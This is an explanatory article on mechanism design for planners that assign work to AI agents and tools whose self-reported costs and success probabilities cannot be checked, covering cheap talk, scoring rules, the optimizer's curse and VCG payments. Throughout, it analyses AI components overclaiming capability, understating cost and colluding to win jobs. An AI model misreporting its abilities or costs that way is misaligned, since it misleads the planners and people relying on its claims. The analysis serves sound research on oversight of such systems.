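# Relying on AI components' own claims about cost and capability when the planner cannot audit them

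## What the planner knows and what it is told

When a job is too large or too varied for one program, a planner divides the work among components. The planner may be a language model, a scheduling program with fixed rules, or a person. The components may be other models, software tools, or AI agents, which are programs in which a language model takes actions on its own. To choose well, the planner needs to know what the job will cost if a given component does it and how likely that component is to succeed. Often the only source for either fact is the component itself or the company that runs it. The component may be mistaken, and if it gains from getting the work, it also has a reason to distort its answer. Economists study such problems in mechanism design, the search for rules that lead to good outcomes even though the participants know things that the rule-maker does not.

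Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, describes a hypothetical but ordinary case. A planning agent is preparing a contract review and needs a summary of the clauses on who compensates whom for losses. It delegates the summary to an agent that advertises this skill in a public registry. That agent runs on a smaller, cheaper model, which writes fluent legal prose but doesn't reliably track which party owes what. Its summary is tidy but wrong. Nothing crashes, and the planner includes the error in the final document. Mittal attributes the problem partly to the listings. Under the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, two conventions by which AI programs publish their services to one another, a listing specifies how to phrase a request but has no field for how often the answers are correct.

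### From report to result

In *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2013), each component privately knows its cost of attempting the job and its probability of completing it. It declares both to the planner and can misstate either. The planner multiplies each declared probability by the value of the job, subtracts the declared cost, and gives the job to the component with the highest result. That component attempts the job and bears the cost whether or not it succeeds. The planner then sees whether the job was completed, and pays. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) has the same structure, with a film company as the planner and contractors that each declare their cost for a rendering job and their own estimate of the chance that they will finish it.

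"Private" means only that the planner lacks the number. The component may not have an accurate number either, and it is a large assumption that a language model can accurately estimate its own abilities when asked.

For example, a job is worth 100 to the planner if it is completed and nothing otherwise. Three components could attempt it.

| Component | True cost | True probability of success | Expected net value |
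|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20 |
| B | 50 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 100 − 50 = 40 |
| C | 70 | 0.95 | 0.95 × 100 − 70 = 25 |

With true reports the planner picks B. Now let A claim a success probability of 0.9 and leave everything else alone. A appears to be worth 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50, beats B's 40, and gets the job. On average the planner receives 20 where B would have brought 40, so the false claim costs it 20. (The shortfall against what A promised is larger, 30, but the planner never had a real chance of that 50.)

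A did not need to claim 0.9, since any claim above 0.8 would have put it ahead of B. Even if C claimed certain success, it would appear to be worth only 30, so an inflated probability from C would not change who does the work. The harm from a false claim therefore depends on how close the contest is, as well as on the size of the misstatement.

### Cost claims, capability claims and the direction of the error

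A cost claim covers the time, money, computing power or tokens (the chunks of text that language model providers usually bill by) that a job will take. A capability claim covers what the component can do, often as a probability of success. A false claim of either kind can win the job. Component A could have kept its honest success estimate of 0.6 and declared a cost below 20 instead of 40.

A component's claim about cost is easier to check after the job than its claim about its probability of success. Somebody can in principle measure the actual cost, and one measurement is enough to show that a claim of 20 was wrong. But if A claims a 0.9 probability of success and fails, that proves little, because a component with a true probability of 0.9 fails one time in ten. Distinguishing 0.6 from 0.9 takes a run of jobs that are similar enough to compare.

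The direction in which a component has an incentive to misreport also varies. Overstating capability and understating cost both help it get chosen. But if the planner reimburses whatever cost the winner declares, the component has an incentive to overstate its cost. B could declare anything up to just under 65, still beat C, and keep nearly 15 more than it spent. Payment rules exist largely to remove this incentive. Understating capability can also hurt the planner. If B would rather avoid the work and claims a capability of 0.7, it appears to be worth 20, so the job goes to C and the planner ends up with 25 instead of 40.

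### Misreport and honest error

The planner would see no difference if A sincerely believed its chances were 0.9, and the loss would still be 20. The two cases differ in how the component's claim, its belief and the facts relate. *Truthful AI* (2021) names these relations: a system is honest if it states only what it believes, undeluded if it believes only what is true, and truthful if it states only what is true. A misreport is a failure of honesty, while an honest error comes from a component that is honest but deluded. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, where an answer counts as honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world, whether or not that model is accurate.

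Errors in two of the links can also cancel out. For example, a component might believe its chance of success is 0.6, claim 0.9, and in fact succeed nine times in ten. It has misreported its belief, but the planner does well to rely on its claim. So a good match between claims and results is not by itself evidence of honesty. For this reason, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, compares a model's statement with its belief and, separately, its belief with the truth.

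*The MASK Benchmark* treats whatever a model's answers consistently reflect as its belief. *Truthful AI* avoids the question of whether AI has beliefs by defining an AI "lie" as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. This definition covers a case that is hard to classify as either honest error or deliberate misreporting. Suppose a company tries many versions of a component's self-description and keeps the one that attracts the most work. That description may overclaim even though neither the model nor anyone at the company ever held a different belief and hid it. Under the belief-based definition this is honest error, but it is biased in the profitable direction, as a misreport would be. Choosing the component with the highest claim adds to the bias, because it favours whichever component happens to err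 upwards.

Whether a component is misreporting or mistaken affects which remedy will work. A reward or penalty can remove the motive to misreport, but it won't correct a component that is already stating its best guess, at least on the current job. Experiments suggest that many AI agents' best guesses about themselves are too high. Researchers have debated for decades whether error or misrepresentation explains low cost estimates for large building projects. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, concluded that error could not account for the low estimates they found and that strategic misrepresentation, "i.e., lying", could. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) allows for both explanations, with optimism explaining less as political and organisational pressure rises. If that carries over to software, the first place to look for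 misreports is where a component, or its owner, has most to gain from being selected.

### Four levels of checking

An audit checks a component's claim against evidence that the component does not control. A component's own log of the tokens it used does not qualify as such evidence, however detailed.

Mittal describes two ways to check a component before the work begins. The planner can set it a task whose answer the planner already knows, or an independent party can test it and sign a statement of the result. This is the only level of checking that lets the planner act on what it learns before it commits the job. Doing it well takes considerable resources, and the result can become outdated overnight if the provider swaps the model without changing the listing.

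Checking after the work usually takes less effort than checking before it, since the work itself supplies the evidence. *The Anarchy of Scheduling Without Money* (2016) describes a line of research in which the planner discovers a machine's true running cost once the machine has finished, and grants or withholds payment accordingly. By then the wrong component may already have done the job, so the check helps only by affecting payments and later choices. It also tests only the component that did the work. If A gets the job, B's claim of 0.9 remains untested.

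The planner may also be unable to tell good work from bad. Friedl and colleagues use the example of a model that labels computer code as correct or faulty while a human engineer grades the labels. When a fault is too subtle for the engineer to detect, the grade records only the engineer's opinion. A planner in that position sees only its own judgment of whether the work succeeded, which may be wrong.

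The planner can check a sample of the claims. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models a planner that commits in advance to a probability of checking each kind of claim and to a penalty for false claims it catches. Its example is Supplemental Security Income, a United States benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, where the agency lacks the resources to verify every applicant. Sampling works by deterrence, because a claimant who does not know whether a check is coming has to weigh the penalty. The planner can also sample claims from components that did not get the job, provided they have produced something to check.

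Or the planner never checks, and takes every claim at face value.

Taken strictly, "cannot audit" rules out the first three levels and leaves only the last. Few planners are that limited on every job. More often, as in Porter and colleagues' model, the planner cannot look inside a component before choosing it but sees afterwards whether the job got done. In this weaker sense, "cannot audit" rules out checks before the work, and perhaps a check of every claim, but the planner can still observe outcomes and check samples. The distinction matters because a guarantee that depends on seeing outcomes is useless to a planner that never sees any.

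### Transfers and honest rules

A component's selection benefit is whatever it gains merely from getting the job. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, list exposure, credit in later routing decisions and influence over the final answer. The planner can counter this benefit with a transfer, which is a payment, reward or penalty attached to a report or a result.

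For a component that an outside company runs, a transfer can be money. A transfer can also be computing time or future jobs. For a model in training, it can be the reward, the number that training adjusts the model to increase. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a reward that subtracted the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer earned 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

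These transfers act on different things. Money influences the company, which decides how to configure and describe its product. Training reward shapes later behaviour, so it comes too late for the current job. A bonus that the planner just mentions in its instructions matters only to the extent that the model responds to such mentions. The theory leaves out these differences by assuming that the component maximises its expected payoff, and that the benefit of being selected and the transfer are in the same currency.

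A badly designed transfer makes matters worse. Porter and colleagues consider a planner that ignores costs, picks the component with the highest declared probability and pays it a fixed sum if it succeeds. Every component then declares a probability of one, because a higher declaration improves its chance of selection and never reduces its pay. A rule is incentive-compatible when no component gains by misreporting. Porter and colleagues require a strong form, in which honesty gives a component its best expected payoff whatever the others declare. In a weaker form, honesty has to be the best choice only when everyone else is honest. Neither form guarantees accuracy, because if A sincerely believes in its 0.9, it will declare 0.9 even if that estimate is wrong.

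A planner could choose among many kinds of rules, including ones that let components bid in rounds, haggle or send coded messages. The revelation principle narrows the search for the best one. Whatever outcome a rule produces when components respond strategically, some rule produces the same outcome by asking for their private information directly and making honesty each component's best reply. Suppose that under some rule every component does best by adding 10 to its true cost. The planner can announce that it will add the 10 itself and then apply the old rule. A component that reports its true cost now gets what it used to get by padding, so it has no reason to pad. The principle is mainly useful for showing that a result is impossible, because if no rule that makes honesty the best reply achieves it, no other rule does either.

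The revelation principle requires that the planner can commit to its rule. *The revelation principle fails* (2020) lists imperfect commitment among the known exceptions, along with competition between several rule-makers and settings where misreporting is itself costly. Partial checks can also break the principle. According to *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021), the principle holds under partial checks only if possible misreports chain together. Suppose a rough test lets a component with a true 0.6 pass as 0.75, and one with 0.75 pass as 0.9, but stops the 0.6 component from passing as 0.9. Because the chain is broken, a rule that tolerates some misreporting may do better than any rule that induces honest reports. The principle also covers only hidden information, not hidden effort, as *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*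 (2026) points out, so it does not let the planner see whether a component really tried.

### Scoring a probability

For capability claims the basic honest rule is a proper scoring rule, a formula that compares a stated probability with what happened, such that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The best-known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the two. Lower is better in that form, so Zhou and colleagues turn it round into a reward:

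score = 1 − (r − y)²

where r is the stated probability and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Suppose component A correctly estimates its chance of success at 0.6. If it states 0.6, it scores 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when it succeeds and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 when it fails, for an average of 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76. If it states 0.9, it scores 0.99 on success and 0.19 on failure, for an average of 0.67. Exaggerating by 0.3 therefore lowers its average score by 0.3² = 0.09. In general, the expected loss from a misstatement is the square of its size, whether the stated chance is too high or too low.

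An exaggerator may still score better on any single job, as A does here whenever it succeeds. Because the average loss from exaggerating is the square of the exaggeration, small exaggerations are penalized very little. The formula guarantees honesty only when the component gains nothing but the score from its report. If A's report also decides whether A gets the job, a selection benefit worth more than 0.09 on the same scale is enough to make A better off claiming 0.9. The formula also requires the outcome, y, so a planner that never learns whether the job succeeded cannot compute the score.

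## What theory says of claims that nobody checks

Without an outcome to score or reward, a planner can only decide how to interpret a component's claim. Economists call such a claim cheap talk, meaning that nobody can verify it and it affects the speaker only through how the listener responds. Cheap talk can still convey information, but how much depends on how closely the two sides' interests align. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model of this relation.

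### A component that wants a little more work than it should get

Suppose a planner has a large batch of jobs, and one component could do some share θ of them well. The component observes θ, while the planner can only treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The component sends a message, and the planner then assigns it a share a of the batch. The planner's loss is (a − θ)², which is smallest when a = θ. The component's loss is (a − θ − b)², which is smallest when a = θ + b. The number b is the component's bias, which here means a difference in aims, not an error of estimation. A component with b = 0.05 has exact information about what it can do, but its loss is smallest when it is assigned five more jobs in every hundred than it can do well.

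Full honesty cannot last in this setting. If the planner believed every claim, a component able to do 0.50 of the batch would claim 0.55. A planner that understood this would subtract 0.05, the component would respond by claiming 0.60, and the planner would have to subtract 0.10. This escalation stops only when claims are vague. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone) the component in effect reveals only which of a few intervals contains θ. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it, and the theorem still holds.

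The number of intervals follows from a short calculation. The planner answers each message with the midpoint of the matching interval. A component whose θ lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two midpoints, or else the boundary would shift. From this condition Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes from MIT, derives a rule for the boundaries:

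next boundary = 2 × this boundary − previous boundary + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If the shortest has length ℓ, N intervals have total length Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N intervals fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

With b = 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the component can convey at most three.

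| Message | Share the component can do well | Share the planner assigns |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

A component that can do 0.40 of the batch would prefer to be assigned 0.45. The middle message gets it 0.30 and the high message 0.733, which is further from 0.45, so it has no reason to exaggerate. The coarse messages keep it honest, but they also make the planner treat a component that can do half the batch exactly like one that can do nearly all of it. The high message is the least informative because it covers the widest range of abilities, while a message admitting low ability is much more precise.

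The number of intervals falls as the bias b grows. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven and a bias of 0.1 up to two, but at 0.25 there is only one, so the message carries no information. If there were two messages at b = 0.25, one meaning "almost nothing" and the other "anything else", the planner would respond to the first with a share near 0 and to the second with a share of about 0.5. Even a component that can do none of the jobs would want a share of 0.25, halfway between the two, and any more able component would prefer the larger share. No component would therefore send the low message, and the planner would be left with its prior guess of 0.5.

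If a component prefers to avoid work, b is negative and the pattern in the table is reversed. Claims of high ability become precise, while "I can't do much of this" covers every ability level from 0 to 0.533. The same model fits cost claims if θ is the true cost and a is the budget the planner grants. A component that keeps unspent budget has a positive bias and tends to ask for too much.

At most three intervals are possible. There is also always an equilibrium in which the planner ignores every message, since a component that expects to be ignored has no reason to say anything useful. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) give reason to expect a more informative outcome. If higher types never send lower messages, and a standard regularity condition holds, a single informative equilibrium survives the removal of dominated strategies, and players who keep adjusting to each other converge on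 it. Both results assume that the planner knows b, which a planner dealing with an unfamiliar vendor's agent probably doesn't.

The planner in this model also cannot commit to a rule in advance, which increases its loss. With b = 0.05, the three messages leave it with an average squared loss of about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it receives no message. If it could commit to giving the component whatever share it requested, the component would request θ + b, and the planner would lose only about b², or 0.0025. So when the bias is small and known, a planner does better by taking claims at face value, and being known to do so, than by second-guessing them. This works only because the component's preferred share is slightly more than its proper share, rather than the whole batch.

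Noise can also help the planner learn more from a biased component. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) models a channel that sometimes replaces the real message with a random one. The planner then discounts what it hears, so a low claim doesn't lower the assignment as far as it otherwise would, and a weak component has less to lose by admitting weakness. Some communication becomes possible for biases between 0.25 and 0.5, where the model without noise allows none. But the benefit can be very small. In the paper's worked example, with a bias of b = 0.1, garbling one message in 126 lowers the planner's loss from 37/1200 to 36/1200.

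### A component that simply wants the job

Many planners pick one component for a job, as in the contest between A, B and C, rather than handing out shares. Each component then gains from being picked, however able it is. This is worse for the planner than any moderate bias. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides by Sobel (2007), says that speakers with different private information must want different things from the listener for their messages to be informative. This case violates that condition. If all speakers want the same thing, they all send whichever message is most likely to get it, and the message reveals nothing. Sobel concludes that this rules out cheap talk about quality. The size of the benefit makes no difference. A component that gains one cent from being chosen, and loses nothing by failing, has as much reason to claim 0.9 as one that gains a thousand dollars.

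A component that wants work can still give useful information about which work suits it. Wolitzky presents an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The buyer's value for each good is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. If the seller says nothing, the buyer buys half the time. If the seller truthfully says which good is better, the buyer's expected value for that good rises to 2/3, and so does the chance of a sale. The seller earns the same whichever good it names, so it has no motive to lie. Similarly, a planner may learn more from asking a component which of two jobs suits it better than from asking how good it is. However, Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, because the speaker is exactly indifferent between its messages. If the component gains slightly more from one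 of the jobs, it may name that job even when the other suits it better.

All of this assumes that the component chooses its message to serve its own goals, but some components may just report what they believe. Suppose half of all components can do a certain job, and all of those say so. If one in five of the rest also claims to be able, a claim of ability is correct 83 percent of the time (0.5 out of 0.6). If four in five of the rest do so, the figure falls to 56 percent, barely above the 50 percent of all components that can do the job. The theory therefore leaves open the empirical question of how many AI components overclaim when they stand to gain.

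### Honest estimates and the lowest bid

Unchecked claims can mislead a planner even when no component has a motive to distort them. Suppose three components would each spend 100 on a job, and each gives an honest estimate that is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. If the planner picks the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 91.5, because picking the lowest favors components that underestimated. Two decision analysts, James Smith and Robert Winkler, named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The expected underestimate grows as the planner consults more components.

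| Components asked | Average lowest estimate | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 94.4 | 100 |
| 3 | 91.5 | 100 |
| 5 | 88.4 | 100 |
| 10 | 84.6 | 100 |

The effect doesn't depend on bell-shaped errors or equal costs. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, which can be stated in terms of costs. The estimate for the component with the lowest true cost is right on average, and the lowest estimate is never higher than that one, so on average the lowest estimate is no higher than the lowest true cost. The chosen component's true cost is at least the lowest true cost. The planner should therefore expect the chosen component to cost at least as much as its estimate, and usually more. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) connects the same bias to overfitting in machine learning, where the model that best fits the data at hand tends to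 do less well on new data.

Every component in the table costs 100, so the planner cannot choose badly among them, but its budget is wrong. That matters when it decides whether to do the job at all. If the job is worth 95, the lowest of three estimates will usually make it look profitable, but the planner loses 5 every time it goes ahead. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, separates error in the winner's estimated value from regret, the loss from failing to pick the best option. It shows that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker wants to reduce.

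When true costs differ, the planner can both pick the wrong component and underestimate its cost. With true costs of 90, 100 and 110 and the same errors, the planner picks the cheapest component 73 percent of the time, and the winning estimate is on average 5.4 too low. The 2006 paper put that shortfall at 2.2. In *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the low figure to an error in their simulation. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce it. With true costs of 80, 100 and 120, the planner picks the cheapest component 92 percent of the time, and the average shortfall drops to 2.1.

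Shared errors also weaken the curse. Suppose two components each truly cost 100, and each is equally likely to estimate 90 or 110. If their errors are independent, at least one estimate is 90 three times in four, and the lower estimate averages 95. If their errors are always the same, the lower estimate averages 100. Components built on the same underlying language model may well make similar mistakes, so asking ten of them would produce less false optimism than the table suggests, but would also add less information.

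### Shrinking the estimates

The standard remedy, which Smith and Winkler proposed, is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the planner expected beforehand. That expectation is the prior. If true costs vary around a mean with standard deviation τ, and estimates vary around the true cost with standard deviation σ (both bell-shaped), Bayes' rule gives:

corrected cost = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

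With a prior mean of 100 and τ = σ = 10, w is one half, and an estimate of 84 becomes 92. If all components cost the same, τ is 0 and every estimate becomes 100, which is correct. The curse disappears because the corrected figure is the average true cost given the evidence the planner used to choose, so choosing introduces no further error.

Shrinking can also change which component gets the job if some estimates are noisier than others. With the same prior, if one component estimates 80 with an error of 20 and another estimates 88 with an error of 5, the corrected costs are 96 and 90.4. The planner should therefore choose the second component, even though its bid is higher.

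Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply these distributions. A company with a long record of results can estimate them. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, do this for product experiments at Meta, where the benefits of changes selected for launch tend to be overestimated. Their method learns the prior from data and adjusts how much it shrinks the estimate for each experiment, which limits the damage from a wrong prior. In simulations and in Meta's own evaluations, it reduced bias more than existing methods. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warned in an earlier version of the paper that Bayesian analysis is arguably especially sensitive to the prior when selection is involved.

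A planner that never sees a true cost has a harder problem than Meta does. It can observe how widely the estimates are spread, but that spread mixes real differences between components with error. If the claims have a standard deviation of about 14, τ and σ could both be 10, in which case w should be 0.5, or the true costs could be identical and the spread all error, in which case w should be 0. Asking each component several times would show how much its answers vary, but not an error that it repeats every time. The planner needs outside evidence to set w with any confidence, such as the experiments that have measured how far AI agents' estimates miss.

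### When the errors respond to the correction

The Bayesian correction assumes that the relation between estimate and truth stays the same while the planner corrects for it. A component can change that relation by misreporting its estimate in order to be chosen. Suppose w is still one half and the prior mean is still 100, and that F estimates its cost at 95 while G estimates its own at 105. If both report honestly, the corrected costs are 97.5 and 102.5, and the planner chooses F. If G claims 94 instead, the planner corrects this to 97 and chooses G, which will cost 102.5 on average.

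Shrinking the claims harder does not help, because as long as the planner applies the same positive w to every component, the lowest claim still gives the lowest corrected cost. G's 94 beats F's 95 at any such setting. The correction changes the planner's budget but not the incentive to undercut. Rejecting implausibly low claims only limits how far components undercut. If the planner discards anything under 70, the claims will gather just above 70.

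If every component understated its cost by exactly 20, the planner could add 20 to each claim and lose nothing. But components differ in how much they are willing to understate, and picking the lowest claim favours those willing to understate most, just as it favours honest estimators whose estimates happen to be too low. Adding the same amount to every claim also hurts honest components. If a job is worth 95 and a component truthfully claims a cost of 90, adding 10 raises the claim to 100 and the component loses the work.

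If undercutting goes far enough, claims no longer depend on costs. Bayes' rule still correctly sets w to 0, so the planner expects 100 from every component. Its estimates are then no longer too low on average, but the claims give it no basis for choosing between components, as when every component simply wanted the job. To do better, the planner would have to correct each component's claims separately, which requires some form of audit.

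Winning bids that turn out too low, like the early estimates behind many cost overruns in public works, could come from honest noise or from deliberate understatement, so the planner can't tell which problem it has by looking only at winners. The losing claims differ between the two cases. In the honest three-component example, the winner's estimate is about 8.5 too low and the two losing estimates are on average about 4.2 too high, so the errors cancel across all three. If the components are understating on purpose, the losing claims will tend to be too low as well. The planner could check this by occasionally giving a job to a component that did not submit the lowest claim and recording what it cost.

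## Payment rules for honest cost claims

Payments let a planner learn far more about costs than unpaid, unchecked claims do. A payment rule can make honesty each component's best choice even if the planner never checks a cost. The simplest setting has one job that every component is certain to complete. A, B and C have costs of 40, 50 and 70, as before.

### Paying the second-lowest claim

If the planner gives the job to the component with the lowest claim and pays it what it claimed, A does better to claim 49 than its true cost of 40. But A doesn't know the other components' costs, so it has to guess how much it can pad its claim. If A expects B to ask for 60, it may ask for 58. If B then asks for 55, B gets the job and spends 50 on work that A could have done for 40. Padding raises the price, and the claims may no longer rank the components by cost.

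Now suppose the planner still picks the lowest claim but pays the winner the amount of the second-lowest claim. A claims 40, gets the job and receives 50. Its claim affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. A earns the same profit of 10 with any claim below 50 and loses the job with any claim above 50. B can win only by claiming less than 40, and it would then receive 40 for work that costs it 50.

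In effect, each component faces a fixed price, the lowest claim among its rivals. It gains from taking the job only if that price is above its cost, and an honest claim wins it the job in exactly those cases. Honesty is therefore its best strategy whatever its rivals' costs are, and whether or not its rivals are honest. The economist William Vickrey published this analysis in 1961.

The argument assumes that a component gains nothing from the job except the payment. If being chosen were also worth 15 to B, its best claim would be 35, and it would take the job from A. The argument also assumes that components know their costs. In the optimizer's curse example, the second-lowest of the ten honest but noisy estimates averages about 90, while the true cost is 100. The winner therefore loses about 10 on average, and a component that noticed this would start adding a margin. Finally, the argument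 assumes that a component maximises its payoff, and only experiments can show whether language models bid that way.

### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule

Most plans need several components. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, extends the second-price idea to them. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest total declared cost and pays each component in it:

payment = cost of the best plan without this component − declared costs of the others in the chosen plan

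With a single job, the best plan without A costs 50 and nobody else does any work, so A receives 50 as before.

Subtracting the component's true cost from its payment gives its payoff:

payoff = cost of the best plan without it − (declared costs of the others + its own true cost)

The component's claim has no effect on the first term. The bracket is the total cost of the chosen plan, with the component's own part counted at its true cost, so the component gains most when that total is as low as possible. The planner minimises exactly this total if the component reports honestly. If it lies, the planner minimises a different sum and can at best choose an equally cheap plan. Honesty is therefore best whatever the other components do, which makes it a dominant strategy. An honest component also never loses money, because the chosen plan never costs more than the best plan without it.

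*Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001), which brought these ideas into computer science, applies the rule to a network in which each link's owner privately knows the cost of carrying a message. The planner wants the cheapest route and pays each owner on it by the formula above. A job that passes through several components in turn has the same structure.

### What honesty costs the planner

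Suppose a job has three stages, and components P, Q and R would each do one for 10. A fourth component, S, could do the whole job for 60. The planner picks P, Q and R, which cost 30 in total. P receives 40, which is the 60 that the best plan without P would cost, minus the 20 that Q and R declare between them. Q and R each receive 40 by the same calculation. The planner therefore pays 120 for work that costs 30, although S would have done all of it for 60.

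The excess is the gap between the two plans, 30, multiplied by the number of components in the winning plan, so long chains of specialised components are the most expensive to keep honest. If the job is worth 100 to the planner, the planner loses 20.

Announcing that the job will be cancelled whenever the payments total more than 100 would remove the incentive to be honest. If P claims 20 instead of its true cost of 10, its own payment stays at 40, while Q's and R's fall to 30 each. The total is then exactly 100, so the job goes ahead and P makes a profit of 30. If P had claimed 10, the job would have been cancelled and P would have earned nothing.

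Changing the payment formula won't help much either. Nisan and Ronen cite a 1977 result by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont that, under mild assumptions, VCG rules are the only truthful ones that always pick the cheapest plan. The planner can adjust a component's payment only by an amount that depends on the other components' declarations. It could charge an entry fee, but a fee large enough to cover its losses may leave some honest components worse off than if they hadn't taken part. The payments also take time to compute, since the planner has to find the best plan again without each component in turn.

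The rule protects against a component that misreports on its own, but not against components that cooperate. In the single-job case, B could agree with A to claim 69. A would still win but would receive 69 instead of 50, and the two could share the difference.

Cooperation can also change who gets the work. Suppose T and U could do a two-stage job for 35 each, and S could again do all of it for 60. If everyone is honest, S gets the job and receives 70. If T and U both claim a cost of zero, they get the job and receive 60 each. The planner then pays 120, and the work costs 70 instead of 60. T would lose 10 if only T claimed zero.

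A company that owned both T and U could do this without anyone else's agreement. Nisan and Ronen point out that a similar rule works when one participant holds several links, but the planner would need information about which components share an owner, and it may not have that in an open registry.

### When the planner wants to finish early

VCG minimises a sum of costs, but a planner that runs jobs in parallel may care more about the makespan, the time at which the last machine finishes. Nisan and Ronen studied how to minimise the makespan when each machine has private information about how long it would take to do each job. A machine's cost is the time it spends working, and it acts to maximise its payment minus that time.

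Their simplest truthful rule runs a second-price auction for each job. The fastest machine gets the job, and the planner pays it the time that the second-fastest machine declared. This minimises total work, but it can assign every job to one machine. *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) gives an example, shown here with illustrative numbers. Suppose three jobs each take 10 minutes on one machine and 11 minutes on either of two others. The rule sends all three to the fast machine, which finishes after 30 minutes, although giving one job to each machine would take only 11 minutes.

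With n machines, the rule's schedule takes at most n times as long as the best schedule. The rule minimizes total work, and no machine works longer than that total. The best schedule contains at least as much work, spread over n machines, so it takes at least 1/n of that total. The bound is tight because the ratio approaches n as the speed difference in Li's example shrinks.

A truthful planner can't just balance the load, as a small example shows. Suppose two machines would each need one hour for any of four jobs, and the rule gives each machine two. Under any truthful rule, each machine is in effect offered a price for every possible set of jobs and receives the set that earns it the most. These prices depend only on the other machine's declarations. Now let machine 1 become almost instantaneous at the two jobs it already has and very slightly slower at the other two. Its prices haven't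 changed, and its current set is now even more attractive relative to every other set, so the allocation must stay the same. Machine 2 still works for two hours, although moving one of its jobs to machine 1 would let everything finish in just over one.

Nisan and Ronen used this argument to prove that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee a ratio below 2. They conjectured that the true limit is n, which would mean that no such rule improves on the simple auction. Over the next two decades, researchers raised the proven limit for general rules from 2 to 2.41, 2.61, 2.75 and 3, and then to a bound that grows with the square root of n. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) proved the full conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*. They study sets of jobs in which only two machines can do any given job in a reasonable time. For every truthful rule with a bounded ratio,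 they find such a set on which one machine receives nearly n times as much work as any machine would have if the jobs were shared out well. More computing power would not remove this limit, because it comes from the need to keep the machines honest.

The planner can do somewhat better by choosing at random. Nisan and Ronen's rule for two machines tosses a coin for each job to pick which machine to favour, and gives that machine the job unless it is more than a third slower than the other. The expected makespan is at most 7/4 times the best possible. For n machines, three papers have proved that no randomized truthful rule can guarantee an expected makespan below (n + 1)/2 times the best possible, even if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average over the coin tosses. These are Li's paper, *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou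 and colleagues, 2026), and *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026).

Li's construction shows where the number comes from. One central machine has a job that only it can do, and it shares one job with each of the n − 1 others. All the jobs are equally long. Since the machines look alike on each shared job, a coin toss gives the central machine half of them on average, for an expected load of 1 + (n − 1)/2. The best schedule gives every machine one job. The hard part of the proof is showing that a truthful rule cannot do much better by taking the whole set of jobs into account. Anastasiadis and colleagues developed their proof with help from AI models, mainly ChatGPT 6. The papers are new, but three proofs of the same bound, each built differently, are good reason to believe it.

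These results describe the worst case, and some planners face an easier problem. If the machines differ only in overall speed, so that each has one private number, Christodoulou and colleagues note that a truthful rule can find the best schedule exactly. The difficulty arises when machines are fast at some jobs and slow at others, which is probably more common among specialised AI components. *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) also reviews results for run times drawn at random. Under certain independence and symmetry assumptions, VCG's ratio grows only about as fast as log n / log log n. With accurate predictions of the run times, other truthful rules stay within a constant factor of the best makespan. So a planner with a good record of past jobs can avoid much of the loss, although it then relies less on the machines' claims.

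### Paying after the work

The limit of n applies to planners that base payments on declarations alone. Nisan and Ronen also considered a planner that sees how long each job took before paying. With that information, their compensation-and-bonus rule achieves the shortest possible makespan.

The planner collects declarations, computes the schedule with the shortest makespan, and lets the machines run. It then makes two payments to each machine:

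compensation = the time the machine actually spent

bonus = − makespan, computed from this machine's actual times and the other machines' declared times

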